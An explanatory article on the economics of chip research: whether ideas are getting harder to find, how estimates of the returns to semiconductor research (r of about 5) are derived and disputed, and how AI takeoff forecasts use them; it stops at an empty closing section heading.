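# Are semiconductor ideas getting harder to find? Evidence on the returns to chip research and its use in AI takeoff forecasts

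## What it means for ideas to get harder to find

Computer chips have improved at a steady exponential rate for about half a century, and economists use them as a test case for how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. In the best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) reported that doubling the density of a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet forecasters of artificial intelligence use the same evidence to argue that chip progress could accelerate once AI systems do the research. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the chance of that at very roughly 65%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. The two claims are compatible, because a technology can get harder to improve and still improve enough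 to make the extra research worthwhile.

A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch, and a modern chip is a small piece of silicon with billions of them. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a continuously compounded growth rate of about 35% a year. Companies have treated this doubling as a target and spent heavily to hit it. AI forecasters usually care more about FLOP/$, the number of arithmetic operations that a dollar of computing hardware buys. Fitting more transistors on a chip has helped to raise FLOP/$, but so have chips that use less energy or cost less to make, so transistor counts and FLOP/$ can grow at different rates. Several kinds of company do the research. NVIDIA designs chips, TSMC manufactures them for other firms, and ASML builds the machines that print circuit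 patterns onto silicon. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips.

### Counting ideas and researchers

Nobody knows how to count insights, so growth economists define an idea by its effect, as a fixed proportional improvement in a technology. Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts as much as going from 1 billion to 2 billion, so a steady flow of ideas produces exponential growth. This definition makes the question in the title *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* slightly different from the one most readers would expect. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been more accurate.

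Research effort is research spending divided by the wage of high-skilled workers. Bloom and colleagues use the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree as the wage. If such a worker earns $100,000, a firm that spends $1 billion on research has 10,000 "effective researchers", even if it spends much of the money on machines and materials.

The measure divides research spending by the wage because wages rise as an economy's technology improves. The same team costs more every decade, so raw spending would show research productivity falling even if a team of fixed size kept achieving the same results. Spending also gives less weight than a headcount does to less talented recruits, provided they earn less, so a hiring boom that brings in less talented researchers inflates the measure by less.

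Research productivity is the growth rate of the technology divided by research effort. If it takes 10,000 effective researchers to keep chip density growing at 35% a year, and some years later it takes 20,000, research productivity has halved even though density is growing just as fast.

### Two models of growth

In an older family of growth models, including Paul Romer's from 1990, research productivity is constant, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. A fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving exponentially forever, and permanently doubling that number permanently doubles the growth rate.

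In whole economies, however, research effort has risen enormously while growth has stayed flat or slowed. Defenders of the older models replied that the extra researchers might have gone into an ever-wider range of products, while the team behind each product stayed the same size and remained as productive as before. Bloom and colleagues studied single technologies such as chips largely to test that explanation.

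Charles Jones, one of the four economists behind the chip study, had proposed a different model in 1995. Economists call it semi-endogenous, because research inside the model drives growth but cannot sustain it without a growing supply of researchers. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives its central equation, which with a scaling constant added reads:

growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

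Here A is the level of the technology, such as transistors per chip, and S is research effort. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace of growth, and its value depends on the units of measurement. It doesn't affect whether growth speeds up or slows down.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to parallel effort. Doubling the number of researchers working at once doubles the growth rate if λ = 1, but raises it by only about 68% if λ = 3/4, because some of them duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 in their main calculations, partly because dividing by the wage already adjusts somewhat for scarce talent and partly because economists have not agreed on a better value.

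The equation represents diminishing returns with β (beta), which sets how fast research productivity falls as the technology improves. At β = 0, research productivity does not fall, and if λ = 1 as well, the equation becomes Romer's. At β = 1, every doubling of the technology halves research productivity. At β = 0.2, the value that Bloom and colleagues estimate for chips, each doubling reduces research productivity by about 13%.

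"Harder to find" thus means that β is above zero, and a researcher's absolute gains can still grow when it is. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A shows that the absolute gain varies with A^(1−β), which is A^0.8 at β = 0.2. Each time chip density doubles, a researcher adds about 1.7 times as many transistors per chip as before. But the chip already has twice as many transistors, so the proportional gain shrinks. In the economy as a whole, where Jones puts β at about 3, even the absolute gains shrink.

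### From λ and β to the returns to research

Forecasters mostly summarize the returns to research with a single number, r, which is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They use cumulative effort because today's technology builds on all the research done so far. A company that doubles its staff does not immediately get chips that are twice as good.

The formula for r follows from the equation in two steps. Suppose that the technology and research effort both grow exponentially, as they roughly did for chips. The left-hand side, the growth rate of A, is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. That happens only if the push from rising effort exactly offsets the drag from rising difficulty:

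λ × growth rate of S = β × growth rate of A

Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of S

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this division of growth rates the "naive" method. They consider it fine for rough work but warn that its results can differ from more careful estimates by a factor of three or more. The method is attractive because it needs only two growth rates and doesn't require a value for λ. With the same growth rates, assuming a lower λ implies a proportionally lower β, so r is unchanged.

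Bloom and colleagues put growth in chip density at 35% a year and growth in research effort at about 7%. These rates give an r of about 5, and a β of 0.2 if λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues report β while the AI forecasters report r, which makes it harder to see how closely the two literatures agree. Davidson and colleagues also start from an r of about 5, although theirs is for FLOP/$ rather than density.

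How much difficulty does a given r imply? Erdil and colleagues solve the equation exactly, and with λ = 1 the solution is that A^β rises in step with accumulated effort. Each doubling of the technology then takes 2^β times the effort of the one before, which is the same as 2^(1/r). At r = 5 that is 2^(1/5), or about 1.15. At r = 0.5 it is 2^2, or 4. If the first doubling takes 100 researcher-years, the next ones take:

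| Doubling of the technology | Researcher-years at r = 5 | Researcher-years at r = 1 | Researcher-years at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 115 | 200 | 400 |
| 3rd | 132 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 4th | 152 | 800 | 6,400 |
| 5th | 174 | 1,600 | 25,600 |
| 6th | 200 | 3,200 | 102,400 |

All three columns rise, so ideas are getting harder to find in each. When the technology doubles five times, the burden doubles at r = 5 and grows a thousandfold at r = 0.5.

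Bloom and colleagues were puzzled that companies kept investing heavily in chips even though research productivity there had one of the steeper yearly falls among their cases. The same arithmetic helps explain this. With λ = 1, the yearly fall in research productivity equals β times the growth rate of the technology. Chips combine a small β with very fast growth: 0.2 times 35% is 7% a year. For the American economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while technology grew by only about 1.5%, so β is above 3. Chips have the lowest β in the study's summary, apart from one of two measures for cotton yields, on which research productivity rose. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the technology improved so fast, probably to meet the demand for better computers, even though each percentage gain in the technology reduced research productivity relatively little.

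### When the technology supplies its own researchers

So far the researchers have come from outside. Under the semi-endogenous equation a team of fixed size faces growth that slows for ever, and steady growth needs a growing team. Now let the technology supply the team. If AI systems do all the chip research, and a fixed budget buys twice as many of them whenever FLOP/$ doubles, then S is proportional to A. Putting A in place of S gives

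growth rate of A ∝ A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the technology improves. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows. Since r is λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1, where growth is exactly exponential. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the same substitution for AI software, and points out that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and later Hans Moravec had already applied it to AI labour that speeds up Moore's law.

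The researcher-years in the table show the mechanism. Suppose 100 researchers achieve the first doubling in a year, and the workforce then doubles each time the technology does. (In reality it would grow continuously, but steps are easier to follow.) At r = 5, the second doubling takes 115 researcher-years, which 200 researchers complete in about seven months. The third takes 400 researchers about four months. At r = 1, the work required grows as fast as the workforce, so every doubling takes a year. At r = 0.5, the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes the threshold, again for software, as whether each doubling of research effort is more than enough to produce the next.

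Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but growth still accelerates if β is smaller than λ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by adding up feedback loops. One loop runs from the technology directly to its own further improvement and has strength 1 − β. The other runs through the researchers that the technology supplies and, in the simple case here, has strength λ. Growth accelerates if the sum exceeds 1. For chips, with λ = 1, the first loop has strength 0.8, so growth would slow toward zero if the number of researchers stayed fixed. Adding the second loop brings the total to 1.8, so growth accelerates when the technology also supplies researchers.

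A history of rising research effort can therefore support the accelerationist case. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, gives the conventional test. If a technology has improved faster than its research inputs have grown, the returns to research have probably been strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty. Chip density passes this test easily, having grown about five times as fast as research effort.

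However, passing the test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the assumption that S is proportional to A. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model overstates the case if progress also depends on experiments that extra thinking cannot replace. This warning seems to apply at least as much to chips, where research budgets pay for equipment and trial production as well as engineers.

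The equation also eventually gives absurd results. At r = 5, each doubling in the example takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 28 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, and treats the infinity as a sign that something outside the model must start to govern growth first. One candidate is the time each trip round the loop takes. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if that delay shrinks towards zero. This would be hard to achieve with chips, because a factory has to make each new design before any AI can run on it.

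The value of r can also change over time. Davidson and colleagues expect it to decline as researchers use up the easier improvements, and to drop below 1 by the time chips approach physical limits. Progress would then follow an S-shaped curve, accelerating only in the lower part, and a past r of 5 does not show how far up that curve chip technology already is.

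## The eighteenfold rise in chip research effort

The β of 0.2 and the r of about 5 come from a single case study, in which Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of chip density with the growth of chip research from 1971 to 2014. They assumed that density grew at a constant 35% a year. Research was much harder to measure, because companies do not report how much they spend on fitting more transistors on a chip.

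### Adding up the research

Bloom and colleagues started from the reported research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment around the world, including Intel, Samsung, Texas Instruments, Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Some of the firms, such as IBM and Toshiba, also did a great deal of research unrelated to chips, so the economists used patents to estimate how much of each firm's spending went to chip research. If a quarter of a company's patents in a given period fell into the international class for semiconductors, they counted a quarter of its research spending.

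The broad measure applies these patent weights only to conglomerates and counts all research spending by specialist chipmakers. The narrow measure applies the weights to every firm. The choice matters a lot for Intel, where semiconductor patents fell from 75% of the total in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Intel was still mainly a processor company in 2010, so the narrow measure may leave out some relevant work. But research on how a processor should operate doesn't necessarily help fit more transistors on it.

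They then divided the spending by the high-skilled wage. A price index would have overstated the growth in research effort, because salaries usually rise faster than prices. *Eroom's law strikes again*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, relates this to Baumol's cost disease, because research depends on skilled people, whose pay follows the productivity of the whole economy rather than their own output. The post treats rising pay as a small part of the problem compared with the difficulty of improving a technology that is already very complex.

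### The result

By 2014 research effort was 18 times its 1971 level, while chip density, by assumption, was still growing at 35% a year. Research productivity had therefore fallen 18-fold, an average of 6.8% a year, or a halving about every ten years. If research productivity had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and density in 2014 would have been doubling about every 40 days.

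The constant 35% growth rate is a simplification. Bloom and colleagues argue that any slowdown in Moore's law would only reinforce their finding, and this is right for research productivity, since more researchers would then have achieved even less. But a slowdown would also reduce r, so a forecaster who assumes constant growth could overestimate the returns to chip research.

A better measure of progress would overturn the finding only if it showed growth speeding up dramatically. Research effort in chips doubled about every ten years, so research productivity could have stayed constant only if the true growth rate had also doubled every ten years. Bloom and colleagues make this argument for all their cases, and add that correcting an error of similar size in every year would not remove the decline.

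### The same numbers as returns to research

An eighteenfold rise in effort sounds like evidence of poor returns, until one counts how often each series doubled. At one doubling every two years, 43 years contain 21.5 doublings of density, which multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. An eighteenfold rise in research effort is log2(18), or about 4.17 doublings. With λ = 1, this gives

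β = 4.17 ÷ 21.5 ≈ 0.19

r = 21.5 ÷ 4.17 ≈ 5.2

Density thus doubled about five times, a roughly 36-fold improvement, for each doubling of research effort. r would have been as low as 1 only if research effort had also grown three-million-fold.

The estimate of r contains little information. Density grows at the same rate every year, so r depends almost entirely on how research effort in 2014 compares with effort in 1971. The data therefore cannot show whether chips improved faster in the years after companies expanded their research most.

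### Which research to count

Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with different sets of firms and different weights. The last two columns of the table show their results, converted in the same way as above.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity | β (if λ = 1) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 | 7.2 |
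| Narrow, some firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 | 6.2 |
| Broad, some firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Intel only (narrow) | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| Intel and AMD only (narrow) | 352-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.5 |

The firms given half weight are conglomerates and newer companies, such as Micron and SK Hynix, that focus on memory chips or on chips for televisions and cars. Even their semiconductor patents may cover work that has little to do with Moore's law. Halving their weight makes total effort grow faster, which implies that these firms did a larger share of the research in 1971 than in 2014.

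Excluding the rows for one or two companies, the estimated rise in research effort varies by a factor of three, from 8-fold to 26-fold, but r only ranges from 4.6 to 7.2. r varies less because it depends on the number of times effort doubled, and a factor of three is only about one and a half doublings.

The Intel figure is misleading because Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the semiconductor research in the data in 1971. Over the next four decades it grew into one of the industry's leaders, so most of the 347-fold rise reflects Intel's growth relative to other companies. The figure also leaves out the firms that did nearly all the research in the early years. Erdil and colleagues describe this as a common problem in young fields, where a narrow measure of research can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Even so, the Intel figure implies an r of 2.5, well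 above 1.

The choice of wage makes less difference. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented. If so, the pay of a graduate of fixed ability has risen faster than the data show, and research effort has grown more slowly. In the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) allow for this by adding 1% a year to wage growth. In a second test, they divide spending by GDP per person instead of by a wage. Research productivity falls by 5.8% a year in the first test and 5.6% in the second, equivalent to effort rising about 12-fold and 11-fold. β still rounds to 0.2, and r is about 6.

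Bloom and colleagues also measured output by total factor productivity, the amount an industry produces from a given combination of labour, capital and materials. This measure has the advantage of coming from industry statistics rather than an assumed trend. Using American semiconductor manufacturing from 1975 to 2011, they find that research productivity fell by a factor of between 5 and 13, depending partly on whether they count research by equipment makers. Those firms belong to a separate industry, but if the price of a new machine does not reflect its full benefit, some of the gain from their research appears in the productivity of the chipmakers that buy the machine. With either of the alternative wage adjustments, Bloom and colleagues get a β of 0.3 for this measure, which puts r a little above 3.

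### Missing research and duplicated research

Chip companies also benefit from research that the data leave out, such as work in other branches of materials science. Bloom and colleagues point out that these spillovers cannot explain the decline they found, because outside research would make measured research productivity look higher. Spillovers would exaggerate the decline only if the outside research had grown more slowly than the research they measured.

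This is a good defence of the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but a weaker defence of an r of 5. If outside research caused part of the improvement in chips, the historical r partly reflects gains that the chip companies did not achieve alone, and expanding chip research by itself would achieve less than that r suggests.

Missing research from the early years would be a more serious problem for their main finding, because it would exaggerate the growth of effort. They took care to include companies such as Fairchild for this reason. Even a large omission would have a moderate effect on r. If true research effort in 1971 was twice their estimate, effort rose ninefold rather than eighteenfold, and r was about 6.8.

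Companies may also have changed their research goals. In slides from 2018, Bloom and colleagues list rising regulation and "defensive" research, meant to protect a firm's market position, among the possible reasons for falling research productivity. They also mention a shift away from chip speed and, in the working paper, a recent move towards saving energy. All of this work counts as research effort but may add few transistors. If its share has grown, density has been easier to improve than the data imply.

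The remaining choice is λ, the returns to parallel effort. Bloom and colleagues use λ = 3/4 as a check. At that value, an eighteenfold rise in effort has the same effect as an 8.7-fold rise with no duplicated work. β falls to about 0.15, but r is still 5.2.

Bloom and colleagues prefer λ = 1 mainly because the wage adjustment already allows for scarce talent. They add that a lower λ would shrink the measured decline without removing it. Erdil and colleagues are less sure that the wage adjustment is enough. They cite 2023 work by Ekerdt and Wu, which argues that an additional researcher may be less productive than the average one in ways that dividing by the wage does not capture. Michael Kremer considered in 1993 that λ might be above 1, because researchers benefit from a larger network.

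They would also expect a lot of duplication and a shortage of talent if an industry tried to double its research within a year. They expect less of both when research grows slowly, as it did in chips, at about 7% a year. AI systems could expand research effort much faster, so a λ of 1 is harder to justify for them than for the past growth in chip research.

### Chips compared with crops and the whole economy

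Corn makes the sharpest contrast with chips. Research effort on corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, slightly more than the eighteenfold rise in chip research between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over that period, while yields of corn and the other three crops that Bloom and colleagues studied only roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015.

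The next table gives Bloom and colleagues' results for each case. Where a crop has two figures, the first counts only research on better seeds, and the second also counts research on crop protection, such as better herbicides and pesticides.

| Technology | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% / −6.2% | 7.2 / 4.5 |
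| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% / −4.4% | 6.3 / 3.8 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% / −3.3% | 6.8 / 3.7 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% / +1.3% | 2.5 / −0.9 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | above 3 |

A β above 3 means the economy needs more than three doublings of research effort to double productivity, whereas chips needed about a fifth of a doubling. Every β for crops is at least 12 times the β for chips, except for the second cotton figure, where research productivity rose. Listed American companies fall in between, with a β of roughly 1 to 2. But the economists had to measure companies' ideas by growth in sales, market value or employment, all of which can change for reasons unrelated to research.

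Research productivity still fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to the rapid growth of chip research. Computers are useful in almost every industry, so demand for better chips justified the expansion even as each improvement became harder to achieve.

According to the semi-endogenous equation, if chip research effort had grown by 4.3% a year, as research effort did in the US economy as a whole, chip density would have grown by about 22% a year and doubled roughly every three years. Research productivity in chips would then have fallen by 4.3% a year, more slowly than in the economy as a whole.

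Comparisons of β between technologies need some care, because β depends on how progress is measured. If a chip's usefulness rises only with the square root of its density, usefulness grows half as fast as density, and β doubles to about 0.4 for the same research. No plausible adjustment of this kind would raise the β for chips to that for corn, but it could bring it closer to the values for other fast-moving technologies.

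The study mostly leaves out other technologies that improve quickly. Bloom and colleagues considered solar panels, the cost of sequencing a human genome and the price of light, but dropped them because they could not measure the research involved. The price of light, for instance, fell because of work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things. Chips have an unusually low β compared with farming and the economy at large, but the study cannot show whether their β is also unusual among technologies that improve quickly.

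## Other measures of chip progress and disputes over the estimate

The estimate of about 5 for r uses the number of transistors on a chip as its measure of output. Buyers care about transistors only because they make computing cheaper, faster or less power-hungry. All of these measures improved together until the early 2000s, but they have since improved at different rates, and r now depends more on which measure is used than on which companies are included.

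### The cost of making a transistor

The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing silicon per unit area multiplied by the transistor's area. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, uses this identity to explain why the cost fell so steadily. Each new generation of manufacturing technology, or "node", made the smallest features about 30% narrower, which halved the area of a transistor. Processing costs per unit area barely rose over the long run, because manufacturers periodically moved to larger silicon wafers. The cost per transistor fell by about 21% a year when new nodes arrived every three years, as was usual until the mid-1990s, and by almost 30% a year once they arrived every two years.

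Both conditions later failed. Intel's two-year cycle ended with its 14-nanometre (nm) node in 2014, and the company did not expect to sell processors from the next node before late 2018. The larger wafers the industry had planned for about 2012 never arrived. NVIDIA and AMD, which pay other firms to make their chips, complained that costs were falling more slowly or not at all. Both skipped the 20nm node for graphics chips and stayed on the previous node for five years.

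Intel maintained that its own costs were still falling at the historical pace, but its figures conflict. In 2012 it told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by about 30% a year in the early 2000s and by 18% a year after 2007. In 2015 it put the earlier fall at only 12–18% a year and the latest one at 19%, so the decline now appeared to have sped up rather than slowed. Flamm thinks Intel probably switched from the density of actual chips to a theoretical density that ignores the extra space needed for wiring.

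### The dispute over processor prices

Memory chips are standardized, so their prices are comparatively easy to track. These prices mostly fell by more than 20–30% a year until 2011, except during a decade of trade disputes after 1985. Over the next five years they generally fell at half their earlier rate or less, though one Korean index rose slightly.

Processors change more from one generation to the next, and economists disagree about how fast their prices have fallen. The official US index shows processor prices falling by 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, put the fall at 42% a year.

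The official index appears to follow the list price of each model over time. This works if a company cuts the price of an old chip when a better one appears, as Intel did within a year for every desktop model it introduced in 2000 and 2001. Intel made such a cut for only about 20% of the models it introduced after 2009. Without these cuts, an index that follows existing models hardly changes, even if each new model offers much more computing for the same money. Byrne and colleagues instead compared chips soon after their release and adjusted their prices for performance on standard test programs.

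Flamm objects that this assumes Intel gave large hidden discounts on older chips but not on new ones. The prices Intel's big customers paid are not public, so he compared its list prices with internet retail prices for 163 processors between 2000 and 2010. If hidden discounts on older chips had spread after 2006, retail prices should have started to drop further below list prices as chips aged. He found no such change. But retail prices are only indirect evidence about large contracts, and his data end early in the period when the two indexes diverged most.

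Both sides agree that the result depends heavily on how one measures quality. When Byrne and colleagues used technical features such as clock speed instead of test scores, their index slowed sharply too. They think these features are a flawed measure of quality, because Intel kept improving performance after clock speeds stalled.

Even an accurate price index may be a poor guide to technological progress. From about 2010, when AMD had become a weak competitor, Intel set out to raise its profit margins, and rising margins can keep prices from falling as fast as costs. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warned in 2006 against reading changes in chip prices or costs as changes in the pace of technology, "even over moderately long periods".

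### Processing power and energy use

Smaller transistors also used to be faster and use less power. In theory, each new node allowed clock speeds to rise by 40% while halving the power per transistor, so a chip could hold twice as many transistors without running hotter. This stopped working around 2004 because a transistor's power use no longer fell in proportion to its area. Manufacturers gave up on raising clock speeds and put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only with software that can divide its work among them. Heat also limits how many cores can run at once, and Flamm cites a projection that by 2018 up to half of them would have to stay switched off at any time.

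Richard Jones, who writes the blog Soft Machines, considers transistor density the wrong measure of output. His data show processor performance growing by 52% a year until 2003, 23% a year from 2003 to 2011, and only 9% a year from 2011 to 2014. He also plots the inflation-adjusted research spending behind each doubling of processing power, which rises by about 18% a year and so doubles roughly every four years. In the density data, the research effort per doubling took ten years to double.

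This implies a much lower r. With λ = 1, the research needed per doubling rises at β times the growth rate of the technology. Growth in processing power averaged about 30% a year between 1988 and 2014, so β is about 0.5 and r is about 2. The true r is probably somewhat higher, because Jones adjusts spending for inflation rather than for researchers' pay, which rose faster. He also calls the plot "a bit crude" because he did not smooth the yearly figures.

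Other performance data show a milder slowdown. Byrne and colleagues find that performance grew 29% a year between 2004 and 2013 on a test that gives more weight to multiple cores. Their figures, like Flamm's, cover desktop processors and exclude graphics chips, which do many calculations in parallel.

### Smaller transistors and better designs

The latest nodes have brought smaller gains in transistor density. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) puts the improvement at about 1.7-fold from the 7nm node to 5nm and less than 1.5-fold from 5nm to 3nm. Each node now takes three to four years, up from 18 to 24 months, so a 1.5-fold gain amounts to growth of only 10–14% a year. These figures measure transistors per unit of area, whereas Bloom and colleagues count transistors per chip, which manufacturers can also raise by making chips larger.

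Sankaralingam, who works at NVIDIA, concludes that the main remaining way to improve performance is architecture, meaning how designers organize a chip. For example, language models process a prompt in a phase limited by arithmetic, then write the answer in a phase limited by access to memory. Using different hardware for the two phases could raise throughput 1.8- to 2.5-fold, but for years chip companies sold uniform designs. He also tested whether language models could do this kind of research by giving them problems from published papers with the solutions removed. They proposed a viable mechanism in 95% of 165 runs.

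Gains of this size are comparable to those from a new node, but they don't establish a growth rate, because a designer can separate the two phases only once. None of these sources has a long series of architecture gains to compare with architecture research, so the r for density may be a poor guide to the returns to chip design research.

### How far r moves

If effort still grew by 6.8% a year but output grew by 20% instead of 35%, r would fall from about 5 to about 3, because r is proportional to output growth. It would fall to 1 only if output grew as slowly as effort.

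The table applies the same 6.8% to each measure, with all growth rates continuously compounded.

| Measure of output | Period | Source | Yearly growth | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | Bloom and colleagues | 35% | 5.1 |
| Transistors per dollar of manufacturing cost | Until about 2012 | Flamm | 23–35% | 3.4–5.1 |
| Processor performance | 1984–2003 | Soft Machines | 42% | 6.2 |
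| Processor performance | 2003–2011 | Soft Machines | 21% | 3.0 |
| Processor performance | 2011–2014 | Soft Machines | 9% | 1.3 |
| Performance per dollar, official index | 2009–2013 | Byrne and colleagues | 6% | 0.9 |
| Performance per dollar, adjusted index | 2009–2013 | Byrne and colleagues | 54% | 8.0 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 5nm to 3nm node | Sankaralingam | 10–14% | 1.5–2.0 |

The rows for short periods are weak evidence about r. Dividing growth rates works best when both series have grown steadily for a long time, and research effort did not grow steadily. With λ = 1 and effort growing by 6.8% a year, the semi-endogenous equation implies that growth takes about ten years to move halfway back to its long-run rate after a disturbance, so a ratio calculated over three or four years may mostly reflect the disturbance.

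### Which inputs drove the improvement

A 2020 post on the blog Nintil suggests that the rise in research effort may reflect Intel's situation more than that of chip research in general. Intel spent far more on research than any other semiconductor company in the data. Between 1996 and 2015 it increased its research spending 6.7-fold and AMD only 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors improved sixfold on one speed test between 2016 and 2020, compared with 1.5-fold for Intel's. Intel may have become worse at finding ideas that were no harder to find than before. But AMD started from behind, may have learned from Intel, and buys its manufacturing from TSMC, whose research spending does not appear in AMD's accounts.

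The blogger then redid the calculation without Intel or AMD, using only TSMC and manufacturing equipment suppliers. Research effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, and the blogger accepted that no plausible choice of companies would make research productivity constant. The recalculation does lower r to about 3.3, which is the ten doublings of density in those 20 years divided by the three doublings of effort.

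Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, calculates that a shift of research away from density could explain the whole decline in research productivity only if density's share of semiconductor research fell from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015, which he finds hard to believe. If the share fell to 25% instead, research effort on density would still have grown 4.5-fold, and r would rise to about 10.

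Chip progress also depends on inputs that don't appear in chip research budgets. Companies build increasingly expensive factories, and they learn from production how to make a larger share of the chips on each wafer work. Flamm adds that better chips lowered the cost of the computers engineers use to design and simulate new ones. Research in other fields also helps. If these inputs supplied 10 of the 35 percentage points of yearly growth, chip research supplied the other 25, and r for chip research alone would be about 3.7. The 10 points are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the true share.

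### What two trends cannot show

Chip research and chip density both rose for more than four decades, but that doesn't show what effect additional research would have had. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand also drove the research. If better chips increased sales, and sales paid for more research, some of the causation ran from density to research effort. With density growth fixed at 35% a year, the data also fit a model in which research has no effect (λ = 0) and density grows by itself. Erdil and colleagues argue that any measure of research effort should at least be able to rule out λ = 0, but report that in practice such measures often can't.

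Transistors do not shrink without research, and a response to demand need not bias the estimate of r. If companies treat the two-year doubling as a target and spend as much as they need to reach it, spending rises exactly as fast as the difficulty does, and the estimate is correct.

There is also some evidence that organized effort changed the pace of chip progress. In the early 1990s the American research consortium SEMATECH sponsored a shared timetable for chipmakers and their suppliers to speed up new manufacturing technology. New nodes then began to arrive every two years instead of every three. Flamm credits the faster pace to this coordination, which is different from a larger research budget.

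Richard Jones points out that research spending, adjusted for inflation, levelled off around 2000, and that growth in processor performance slowed soon afterwards. At β = 0.2, ten years of flat research effort would cut growth from 42% a year to about 23%, close to the observed rate. But the heat problem also explains this slowdown, and it better explains why clock speeds stalled so abruptly.

Steady trends also cannot separate λ from β. For example, λ = 1 with β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1 both give an r of 5, so both pairs predict 35% growth when effort grows by 7% a year. But if effort rose tenfold overnight, growth would at first rise tenfold with the first pair and only about threefold with the second.

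Erdil and colleagues explain that telling such pairs apart takes at least four measurements of the technology, and more if the data are noisy. The equation has three unknowns, λ, β and θ, and each interval between two measurements provides one constraint on them. Extra years of data add no information if both series grow at constant rates, because every interval then provides the same constraint. The chip data help little, because Bloom and colleagues assume that density grows at a constant rate.

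### Exponential growth as a yardstick

The economist Brad DeLong objected to the word "harder". An early draft of the chip study estimated that research effort had risen 25-fold. DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, compared this with the growth in chip density, which had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, to some 32 million times its original level. He thought it unsurprising that the next doubling, to 64 million times the original density, should take 25 times as many researchers as the first. By his numbers, each researcher was adding more than a million times as many transistors as before. Later that year, DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, asked why proportional growth should be the benchmark.

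Bloom and colleagues partly accept the point and have conceded that their title could have asked about exponential growth. They add that patent statistics for most of the 20th century fit their definition of an idea as a proportional improvement.

Clancy answers the objection more fully, using the example of cooks who invent one recipe a year. The number of recipes grows by 10% a year when there are ten but by only 1% when there are 100, although inventing a recipe has become no harder. Some of the growth models being tested do assume constant absolute gains like this, but from a fixed amount of real resources rather than a fixed number of people. As the economy grows, each researcher has better equipment and so uses more resources. In these models, a constant number of researchers should therefore still produce exponential growth, which the chip data contradict.

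When AI does the research, proportional growth is the natural measure of progress, because each doubling of FLOP/$ doubles the AI workforce, whether chips start with a thousand transistors or a billion. DeLong's objection therefore matters more for the question in the study's title than for the estimate of r.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, instead question whether ideas are what has become harder to find. They followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen. Firms with faster patent growth also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this link stayed fairly steady. The average growth of firms, after accounting for their patents, declined. Patent counts are an imperfect measure because changes in patent law can affect how much firms patent, but the paper's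 2025 version found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting.

Their headline results cover the whole economy, not chips specifically. They also use patents, while Bloom and colleagues count transistors. If chip companies followed the general pattern, they obtained more patents per researcher but each patent added less to density, and the r for density would be the same. The findings matter more for forecasts about the whole economy. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that adding many AI researchers is the obvious remedy only if low gains per researcher are holding growth back.

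## How takeoff forecasts use the chip estimate

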